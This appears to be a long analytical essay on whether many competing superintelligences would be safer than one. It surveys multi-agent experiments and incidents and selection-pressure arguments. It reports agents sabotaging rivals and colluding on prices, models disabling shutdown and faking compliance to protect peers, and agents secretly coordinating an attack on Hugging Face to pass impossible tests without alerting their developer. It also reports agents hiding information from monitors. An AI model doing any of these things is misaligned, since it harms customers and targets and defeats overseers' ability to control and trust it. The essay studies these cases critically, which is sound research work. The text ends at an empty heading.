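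Watching what models choose is a better way to learn their goals than asking them, but models with different goals can make the same choices, and adding more dilemmas won't fix that. For example, a system that cares about people, one that wants people's approval, and one that wants high scores might give the same answers to all 15,000 questions, because while they are weak, each does best by being helpful. With enough power, the second could manipulate people into approving of it, and the third could take over the computer that calculates the scores.

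Passing a test is weak evidence that a system is aligned if misaligned systems usually pass it too. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, aligned systems pass a test 99 per cent of the time, and misaligned ones pass 95 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is aligned rises only to 10.4 per cent. If misaligned systems passed just 5 per cent of the time, it would rise to 69 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many misaligned systems the test catches, and nobody knows that for systems clever enough to recognise tests.

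Much of the worry about hidden goals assumes that a system has one overriding goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that no capable mind could work that way, because an agent that judged every possible course of action by its effect on one goal would never finish. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go about 4 × 10^88 ways, and real life offers far more options.

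Animals cope because evolution has given them many partial values, such as fear and disgust, which direct their attention and limit one another. Heylighen thinks that language models pick up a similar mixture from human writing. He therefore rejects the claim, common in writing on AI risk, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. He argues that a model that had learned from human texts would never consider turning people into paperclips, because that step would seem implausible to it.

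Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen's argument, because chess programs can't examine 4 × 10^88 games either, yet they beat every human player while pursuing only victory. They use learned estimates of which positions look promising. These estimates fill the role Heylighen gives to competing values, but they all serve one goal. His argument also applies less well to agents that developers have rewarded for results than to systems that mainly imitate text. A mind with a hundred competing values might still leave out human welfare or give it very little weight.

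If Heylighen is right, though, systems that all absorbed their values from human writing would resemble each other and, roughly, humanity, so both r and p would be high and the number of systems would matter less. Heylighen also holds that language models have no goals beyond what their users ask for. In that case, twelve systems with twelve owners would differ as much as the owners do, and the main danger would be what people told them to do.

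### From present models to superintelligence

Present models are decent evidence about how the industry works. Companies in rival countries built models with very similar stated values without planning to. Two companies' models can share nearly all their mistakes without any public link between them. But developers' training choices can probably change how often a model cheats by a factor of ten or more. The goals of a dozen systems from a dozen builders would therefore be far from independent, but they would not be identical.

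The value of r for superintelligences is much harder to estimate. To measure it, researchers would need several systems whose real goals they knew, and they don't have even one. More accurate models tend to share more errors, which suggests that r might rise with ability. But a superintelligence would make few of the factual errors that these studies counted, and systems that agree on every fact can still have different goals.

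Many of the models in the studies of values, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also several generations old. The first superintelligences may learn continuously and design their own successors, which could gradually undo the similarities that human developers built in. Suppose the correlation between two systems, r, starts at 0.8, and each redesign has a 10 per cent chance of replacing a system's goals with a fresh, independent draw. After both systems have been redesigned ten times, r would be about 0.1. Systems that started out aligned could also lose their good goals this way. But if the systems copied each other's best designs, as companies do now, they might stay alike.

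Developers could also deliberately make their systems different, for example by training them on different text or with different reward methods. Whether they should depends on how likely their methods are to produce an aligned system. If there were 50 systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, variety would greatly improve the odds of getting at least one aligned system. But if there were a dozen, each with a 90 per cent chance, and a single misaligned system could destroy the world, people would be safer if every developer used the same method.

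## How AI agents behave towards each other in experiments and incidents

A dozen systems with different goals could fight, avoid each other or cooperate, and people's safety depends heavily on which they do. There are no superintelligences to observe, but companies already run many AI agents in the same software projects, markets and networks. During 2026, researchers have seen such agents sabotage each other, fix prices and, in one case, attack another company together. They have also seen agents make peace, refuse to join in and repair damage they had done.

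*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents into three types. Agents may fail to cooperate when they have the same goal (*miscoordination*) or when they have different goals (*conflict*). In the third type, *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

People who expect a war between superintelligences worry about conflict, while Yudkowsky's coalition of 20 systems is an example of collusion. Miscoordination could do harm even if every system had good goals. Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, says that developers want agents that cooperate without secretly colluding and resist exploitation without starting fights. Nobody yet knows how to train for all of this at once.

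### Agents with the same goal

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) reports examples of all three failures among copies of its Claude models. In one experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

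Another experiment tested whether a group would listen to a member who knew something the rest did not. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, and the facts showing that the other was better were each known to only one agent. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. Wu's hope that well-meaning systems would correct each other depends on this ability, because a single system that notices a mistake has to persuade the others.

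Mythos 5's result suggests that more capable systems may largely overcome this problem. The identical choices are harder to dismiss because they come from shared training rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different companies.

### A turf war over one program

In the same study, Anthropic's researchers gave three copies of one model access to a program written in Python and told each to rewrite it in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

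With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage them. They locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. The three agents were the same model with different instructions, so the conflict did not require different values.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: by force, when one agent locked the others out; in passivity, when all but one gave up; or in a truce, when all three agreed on a way to settle the matter. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce.

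However, the agents reached these truces in different ways. In many successful runs, they realised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. In some runs with Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then gave up its advantage. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. In one of these contests, the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

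The runs in which a winner gave up its advantage are perhaps the most encouraging, since that agent could have kept what it had taken. The contests are more worrying because at least two of the three sets of instructions had to fail, and the agents decided which ones without asking the people who might have given them. Superintelligences could likewise reach a deal that looks civil but leaves people out.

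It is also unclear why Mythos 5 made peace so often. Anthropic found that the ability to settle conflicts did not simply rise with capability, and that more capable models can use force more quickly. A LessWrong post about the study, also called *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the question of whether the truces emerged on their own or came from deliberate training in cooperation. If training produced them, developers can teach restraint, but a system whose developer didn't teach it might not have any.

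That matters because each run used three copies of the same model. Suppose a truce requires all three agents to be willing, and each decides independently. A truce rate of 98 per cent then means each agent is willing about 99.3 per cent of the time. Replacing one agent with a model that is willing only half the time would cut the truce rate to 49 per cent. One aggressive system could therefore undo much of the good that careful developers had done.

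Training can also push the same company's models the other way. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses. Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

### Sellers that keep prices high

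Cartels are the best-studied form of collusion between AI agents. For *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which agents sold competing goods. In each round, every agent set a price and then saw how much it had sold and earned. Most agents used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "myopic" ones to consider only immediate profit.

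| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler learning program | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Two patient agents kept prices high without any agreement, and wrote in their reasoning that they needed to avoid a price war. Three sellers charged more than two, but adding more sellers eventually ended the collusion. Differences in patience, information or type of algorithm also weakened it. A difference in size was the only kind that did not, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed it. This matters because rival superintelligences might well differ in strength.

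A standard economic model shows why a cartel is harder to sustain with more sellers. Suppose *n* sellers of identical goods share a total profit of *M* per round by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts the rest takes all of *M* for one round, and then a permanent price war leaves everyone with no profit. Let δ measure a seller's patience from one round to the next, as it did from year to year in Thompson's model. Keeping the price high is worth (*M*/*n*)/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth *M*, so the cartel holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.92 for twelve.

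By the same formula, sellers who are patient enough can maintain a cartel of any size. Superintelligences might be that patient, as Thompson expects, and they might also be very good at noticing when one of them cheats. In that case, having many of them would protect people much less than the experiment suggests.

Anthropic's study gives another reason not to treat five sellers as a safe number. Its researchers put three to eight Claude agents in a similar market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices can also result from honest competition, and Anthropic does not report how far the prices were above the competitive level, but the explicit agreements leave little doubt that the agents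 with a private channel were colluding.

Collusion may not require separate agents that learn to cooperate. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) use a mathematical model to study how two sellers can end up colluding because both leave pricing to the same language model.

Governments break up human cartels partly by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest similar incentives for AI agents, such as letting the first agent to report a cartel keep its earnings. They also see obstacles that human cartels don't present. A developer could change a banned agent slightly and return it to the market under a new name, and harmful collusion is often hard to tell from useful cooperation.

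All these sellers had instructions to make money, and high prices helped them do so. The experiments therefore show quite a lot about what happens when several AI systems have goals that conflict with people's interests, though little about what goals AI systems would have without such instructions.

### Models that protect other models

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported a kind of unprompted collusion between AI models. They gave a model a simple task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and mentioned that the two had interacted before. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the researchers' own centre, all seven models tested took some action to protect the other model, at rates of up to 99 per cent in some conditions. A later version of the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier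 Models*, added Claude Opus 4.5 and found the same result. The models put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply, and tried to copy the other model's files to another server.

The eight models came from three American and three Chinese developers, so the behaviour is not peculiar to one company. But this does not show that a model would protect a rival company's model as readily as one from its own company, which is the question that matters most for a world of competing superintelligences. The models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, though less often than friendly ones. The 99 per cent figure is the highest rate, not the average.

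In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai argued that the result was unsurprising because the models had learned from human writing and humans tend to protect each other. The models may therefore have been imitating people rather than acting out of loyalty. Other critics suspected that the models knew they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes only what the models did, not their motives.

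Prompt wording is another possible explanation. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

An AI monitor's motive for hiding another AI's failures hardly matters to the people who rely on it. If ten independent monitors each hide failures 99 per cent of the time, none of them will report a failure in 90 per cent of cases. If each hides failures half the time, that falls to about one case in a thousand. Drexler's plan to have systems check each other could therefore work if monitors hid failures at a moderate rate, but not at the highest rates in this study.

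These experiments don't show whether an AI system protects other AIs because it has copied human loyalty or because it expects their help later. The difference matters for predictions about superintelligence. A system that had copied human loyalty might also be loyal to people, though further training could weaken either loyalty. A system that expected help in return would be much more dangerous.

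### A thousand agents from one developer

The largest known case of collusion began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

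Many of the agents had received exercises that were impossible because of an error, and they were looking for another way to pass. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. They also organised themselves well. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work to further agents. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the group useful information.

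The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If each agent had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting OpenAI, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far lower, or their decisions were closely linked. The second explanation is plausible, since the agents read each other's messages and some gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

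The 1,200 agents were probably not a representative sample, either. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Many of the tens of thousands that never joined might have reported the attack if they had known about it.

All the agents came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says a single research prototype, which the company never meant to release, was mainly responsible. The agents were therefore numerous but had very little diversity. The incident is strong evidence that a thousand similar agents may fail to check each other, but much weaker evidence about a thousand agents from rival developers. It doesn't show that agents with different final goals can reach a deal, because these agents were all trying to pass the same kind of test and one good cheat would have helped them all.

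Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more likely to follow their peers. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission by leaving information for each other in public code. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably one from a different family.

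The investigation also has limits. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. METR's small team had six days on the company's premises and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material.

### Restraint, and how groups lose it

Some agents in the Hugging Face attack held back. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong page about METR's report, quotes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Axios describes another that would not delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", though it went on using the access it had gained. A third wanted to contact a real person but gave up the idea when a peer vetoed it. These agents limited the damage a little, but none stopped the attack.

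*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and others, suggests why a few agents with scruples may not be enough. It compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business aim such as profit conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs based on real cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software projects, including one to build a news recommender that would attract readers without spreading misinformation.

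In all 12 tasks, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics than single agents. One of the widest gaps was in a task where a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent, an Opus 4.1 model, refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending. A team of the same models proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically.

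Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. An agent responsible for financial projections concentrated on those, and often nobody kept track of the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent did raise concerns, others sometimes ignored its emails or left it out of later conversations. This is a reason to doubt that a minority of aligned systems will protect people, since the majority may be able to work around them.

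However, the effect depends on the model. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed a much smaller gap on the consulting tasks. Models from other companies also showed a smaller gap, but they scored lower to begin with on following Anthropic's principles. Changing the team's structure, for example from a hierarchy to a flat group, made little difference.

Newer models were also less likely to attack in replays of the UK institute's case, an attempted attack on a public software project. Claude models released later began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays, compared with 83 per cent for the model in the original incident. That figure comes from *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), whose own experiments tested whether outside rules could restrain agents that did not restrain themselves.

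### A town without police

Hyland-Wood and colleagues started from Emergence World, a simulation that the New York company Emergence AI built to see how agents would behave over several weeks. According to Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, four simulated towns each ran on a single company's model, and a fifth used a mixture of all four models. Each town had ten agents, which could work, talk, vote on laws, steal, attack each other and burn down buildings. Agents had to earn credits to keep their energy up, and those that ran out eventually died. Nothing enforced the towns' constitution.

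| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 |

The Grok agents all died within four days, and the GPT agents died within a week because they did not earn enough to live on. The mixed town is the closest experiment to a world of AI systems from different builders. It did worse than the average of the other four towns, which had a mean of 217 crimes and five survivors. Its agents also disagreed more, rejecting 37 per cent of proposed laws, according to DigiconAsia, while agents in the Claude town approved 98 per cent.

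Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but in the mixed town they stole and intimidated others to survive, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Deepak Akkil, who created the towns, told the magazine Shaastra in *How AI agents societies evolve* that both hugs and crimes tended to spread from agent to agent.

One mixed town is weak evidence about diversity. These figures come from a single run of each version, though Emergence AI says that it ran each several times with broadly similar results. The models were also fairly small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the published records and found that agents seemed to have died from lack of energy, not violence, and that criminals had gained nothing of value from their crimes. So the violence was probably not the kind of struggle for resources that theorists fear between superintelligences.

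### The same town with rules

Emergence AI's program is not public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town. They filled it with Grok agents because the Grok town had been especially violent. In the later experiments, they also made crime profitable. In one set of runs, they compared four ways of dealing with crime.

| Rules | Crimes in five runs | Crimes without the worst offender |
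|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, with uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, with certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| The system refuses criminal actions | 0 | 0 |

Punishment did not reduce total crime, because one agent, Anchor, committed about 90 per cent of the crimes and ignored the punishments. Anchor had instructions to stir up conflict, including by "physical confrontations", and it treated being reported as more conflict. The other agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was likely, though five runs are too few to tell how much of that was chance. In a later experiment, sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time.

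If AI systems respond like Anchor, rules that rely on punishment will fail against the systems that most need restraining. That would count against Hanson's hope that the fear of being next would keep AIs law-abiding. But Anchor was instructed to seek conflict, so it is a poor model of an AI that cares about its property.

Refusing criminal actions worked every time by design, because each action had to pass through a system that checked it against the rules, and the agents had no way to attack that system. The harder problem is who controls the system. In the last experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the checks. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest, but when it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. The victims did not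 fight back or try to expel the cheats.

In ten runs where every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the software behind that record, so they have an interest in its success, but they announced their experiments in advance and published every run. Their result supports the view that rules matter more than the number of AIs, provided that no single party can control enforcement. A shared record for superintelligences would also have to withstand their attacks, which this experiment did not test.

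### What carries over to superintelligence

The Hugging Face attack is more worrying when considering superintelligent agents, because any group that today's models can form behind their developer's back should be easier for a superintelligence to form. But it was a single event under unusual conditions, so it can show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen. The town with enforced rules is less reassuring for more capable agents, because its success depended on the agents being unable to tamper with enforcement.

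The pricing experiments apply to superintelligent AIs better than most, because any systems that wanted resources and could observe each other would have similar incentives. However, collusion probably would not fail at the same number of sellers, because more patient systems that could talk freely might sustain much larger cartels.

Differences in motive are hardest to account for in the turf war. A system that secretly wanted control would also agree to a truce while it was no stronger than its rivals, so a truce between equals doesn't show whether a system is peaceful or waiting for an advantage. A better test would secretly give one agent a decisive advantage and a strong reason to use it, then see whether it still agreed to a truce. The few Mythos runs in which a winner gave up control come closest to this, but those agents were only trying to rewrite a program. A system could also behave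 well only because it recognised the test.

No experiment in this section tests the strongest models from rival developers together, with conflicting aims and with people who could lose something they need. The mixed town used models from rival developers, but the models were small and all the inhabitants were AI agents.

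## Whether competition would wear away concern for humans

Suppose a dozen superintelligences all began by caring about people, and none was strong enough to overpower the rest. That would be about the best result people could hope for from many systems, but it might not last. Looking after people takes resources, so if one system put all its resources into growth instead, it would gradually outgrow the other eleven. It could gain most of the power without attacking anyone. This tendency for the systems that grow and spread fastest to end up with most of the power is called *selection pressure*. If it were strong enough, the goals developers gave their first systems would matter less in the long run than which goals spread best.

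### How selection could work on AI systems

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a world of "uploads", people who have scanned their brains and run as software. Uploads could copy themselves and buy skills such as arithmetic from specialised programs. An upload that insisted on doing its own arithmetic would lose ground to more efficient rivals. Competition might eventually leave a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers would still be conscious but do nothing except drudgery.

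Bostrom argued that past progress gives little reason to expect evolution to lead to a good future, though he did not predict either outcome. The argument applies equally to AIs that care about people, because they too would spend resources on something that doesn't help them grow.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the idea to AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which involves genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three. Companies and armies adapt them to different purposes, developers build new models from old ones, and customers adopt some models much more widely than others.

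Hendrycks gives the example of a company that tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls such an AI selfish, meaning only that it spreads at others' expense. Behavior can be selfish in this sense even if the animal doesn't understand why it works. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner.

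Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a similar warning for several years. In an interview with BNN Bloomberg (2024), he imagined two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one "will grab more data centers" to make itself smarter, and the most competitive one wins. According to Noema, Hinton expects competition between superintelligences to favour the most aggressive. At a conference covered by Fortune (2026), he traced human tribalism and loyalty to strong leaders to millions of years of fighting between bands of chimps.

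The three conditions show that some traits will spread, but not which ones. At present people do most of the selecting, since they choose which models to buy and who gets the data centres, and breeders turned wolves into dogs the same way. Hendrycks replies that customers select AIs that *appear* useful, which also rewards flattery and concealment. People also stop doing the selecting once AIs earn their own money or design their own successors. In Hinton's scenario, the chatbots have already reached that point, because they can take data centres without asking anyone.

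A superintelligence might also stop its own goals from changing. Bostrom thought that error-correcting codes could make accidental changes in copying extremely rare. But a system that learns may change its aims without any copying error. Even if no goals changed, selection could still act on differences that existed at the start. If twelve systems started at the same size, and eleven grew at 9 per cent a year while the twelfth grew at 10 per cent, the twelfth would be as large as all the others combined after about 240 years. So if uncaring systems grow faster, starting with very few of them only delays their dominance.

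### What a small difference in growth does

Take two groups of AI systems that are equal in size. Both could grow at 10 per cent a year, continuously compounded, but the caring group spends a tenth of its income on people and so grows at 9 per cent. If *d* is the difference between the growth rates and *t* is the time in years, the caring group's share of total wealth is

1/(1 + e^(*dt*)).

With *d* at 0.01, that share falls from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent after 100 years, and to 0.7 per cent after 500.

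The caring group's share shrinks sooner when growth is faster. If the uncaring group grew at 100 per cent a year and the caring group at 90 per cent, the caring group's share would fall to 27 per cent after ten years and 0.7 per cent after 50. If the uncaring group doubled every month and the caring group still spent a tenth of its income on people, its share would fall to the same levels after about 14 months and six years. The decline depends on the number of doublings and the fraction of income that goes to people.

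| Income spent on people | Caring group's share after 10 doublings | After 44 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 48% | 42% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 49% | 48% |

The middle column accounts for limits on growth. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, so energy use could double about 44 times before reaching the sun's output. If wealth depends on energy, no group can double its wealth much more than 44 times without leaving the solar system. Growth at 10 per cent for 500 years would take 72 doublings, which is well beyond that limit. A group that spent 1 per cent of its income on people would therefore still hold about 42 per cent of the power when the sun's energy ran short, while one that spent 10 per cent would barely be able to compete.

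The calculation also assumes that spending on people rises in step with income, but it might not have to. Suppose each group starts with wealth of 100 and earns 10 a year, and the caring group spends 1 of that on people. If it keeps spending exactly 1 a year, its share of the total wealth falls to about 47 per cent and stays there, whereas if it spent a fixed percentage of its income, its share would keep shrinking. Keeping people safe and comfortable looks much more like a fixed cost, since their number probably won't grow 20-trillionfold. The selection argument is therefore considerably weaker against systems that want to give people good lives than against systems that want to devote a constant share of their wealth to human purposes.

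A group that loses share can still grow richer. After 100 years at 9 per cent, the caring group is about 8,100 times as rich as it was at the start. Bostrom distinguished between being outcompeted in the ordinary evolutionary sense, where the losers run out of resources and die, and holding a steadily smaller fraction of a growing total. He still counted the smaller fraction as a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have served better purposes. People who mainly want to survive and live well might disagree, provided the winners respected their property.

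### Copying the winner and spending later

Systems that care about people could build up resources first and use them to help people later, instead of helping throughout, as assumed so far. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the idea that systems acting for people can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. The name comes from the mathematics of games, where a "strategy-stealing" proof shows that one player could use the other's supposedly winning method. A system that aims to make paperclips must first gather energy, computers and influence, and a system that aims to help people flourish can gather them in exactly the same way, differing only in how it eventually uses them.

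If every system follows the same strategy, none has an advantage. If eleven out of twelve systems cared about people, those eleven would then keep about eleven-twelfths of the power on average, however fierce the competition. Caring about people would not slow their growth, because they would postpone most of their spending on people.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how far this works in a talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025). He first set aside some easier problems. Human workers almost certainly won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but human values might still do well, just as a parent who can't fight can protect a child by hiring a guard. AI may be harder to direct towards good ends than towards easily measured ones such as clicks, but better alignment methods could solve that. Arms races and other contests that leave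 every side worse off are serious, but every side has a reason to agree to stop.

According to Carlsmith, the problem is hardest when good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage. The clearest case is competition with a "locust-like" system, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If such a system reached a new galaxy, it might be able to burn nearly all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. A system that wanted paperclips would refuse to do this, because it needs the galaxy to make them from, and it would gladly sign a treaty against such waste. The locust-like system would burn the galaxy and would have no reason to sign, because burning galaxies is what it wants. A system that cared about people would gain nothing for them by copying this strategy, because it would have nothing left to use for them.

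An audience member asked whether failures of the assumption might hurt bad systems as often as good ones. Carlsmith replied that it was slightly unfair to choose the opponent, since the argument then needs only one value system that does better than good values. Real competition might never produce a pure locust, but Carlsmith thought there was still a gradual pull in that direction, because a system that comes to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage each time.

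The other failures seem more likely in the near future. The most serious is that people are fragile. A system that cares only about paperclips can fight a war that ruins the atmosphere, while one that protects people needs clean air, farmland and a stable climate throughout the war. It can't put off providing these, because people who die in the meantime won't benefit later. Rivals can also threaten the people it protects, and it has no equally effective threat to make in return.

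Scruples also have competitive disadvantages. A system that will not lie, steal or make others suffer has fewer strategies to choose from, as in Hendrycks's example of the two companies. Carlsmith adds that careless systems might outpace those that stop to reflect, even if the careless ones make mistakes by their own standards. A system that cares about people also has to make sure that it and its successors keep caring, while a system indifferent to its successors' goals does not. If each redesign carried a 1 per cent chance of losing concern for people, and nothing restored it, only 37 per cent of systems would still care after 100 redesigns, or about two years of weekly redesigns.

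People's own choices could matter as much as any of this. An owner might want an AI to buy a house now instead of gathering influence for the next century. That is a sensible wish, but an owner who acts on it is not copying the winner's strategy. So Christiano's assumption is a good reply to the claim that competition *must* destroy concern for people, but it is much less convincing as a forecast of what humans and their AIs would do.

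### Whether competition might favour kindness

Competition among AIs might favour some traits that people admire. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave a talk on this in December 2025, later posted as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). In an online discussion of the talk under the same title, a commenter read parts of it as suggesting that competition might favour friendship, play and even democracy after human-level AI arrives. The commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI that obtains more chips can fill them with copies of itself that pursue still more chips, so it has little need of friends.

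Carlsmith left the matter more open. A world of locusts would still contain spaceships and superintelligent minds, and it might contain a great deal of consciousness if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Cooperation could also survive because it is useful. But cooperating with useful partners is different from being kind to the weak, who would include people.

Richard Ngo argued at an earlier meeting, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, that beings of very unequal power should aim for healthy relations like those between parent and child. This model is attractive, but parental care evolved because children carry their parents' genes. Caring for people would not help an AI spread anything of its own unless human buyers or laws rewarded that care.

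### Limits on competition

If some systems have an unavoidable advantage, people can only restrict what those systems do with it. Bostrom considered preventing uncaring agents from arising, but thought this could require a completely static society and would fail anyway if some of the original agents were already uncaring. His alternative was to change which agents do well, for example by taxing ruthless efficiency and subsidising the things people value.

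A tax would not have to be large. If the two groups in the first example were equal in size, moving half a per cent of the uncaring group's wealth to the caring group each year would make both grow at 9.5 per cent. But if a third group of the same size stayed outside the arrangement and grew at 10 per cent, its share would rise from a third to about 45 per cent after 100 years and 86 per cent after 500. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because selection would otherwise start again between the places that taxed and the places that didn't. States that foresaw this might abandon their policies early.

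The risk that competition would wear away concern for humans is probably the best long-term argument against a world of many systems. It supports having only one AI less than it seems to, because an unbreakable treaty among all twelve systems would also count as a singleton. The treaty would have to cover every system able to grow quickly, including those not yet built.

Dividing resources early might demand less. If several groups set out from the same place to settle the galaxies and one travelled 1 per cent faster, it would reach every new galaxy first. If they had agreed beforehand to settle different parts of the sky, the slower group would have filled only about 3 per cent less space than the faster one, and would keep what it had. Similarly, a caring group that spent a tenth of its income on people would hold 4.5 per cent of the sun's energy after an open race, but half under a secure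 equal division, though it would take longer to fill its half.

A division like this is secure only if defending territory takes fewer resources than seizing it. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this in space at about 80 per cent, because targets are far apart and attackers must send a lot of material a long way. On that view, ignoring locusts altogether would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. But the commenter added that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy to hit. Nobody has tested any of this, so the 80 per cent figure is little more than an informed guess.

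Limiting competition is also dangerous, because anyone strong enough to forbid certain kinds of mind and cap everyone's growth could also become a tyrant or stop all further experiment and learning. Carlsmith compared this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Carlsmith still concluded that the best futures would need considerable restrictions on competition, at least against locusts.

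### Losing influence with no hostile AI

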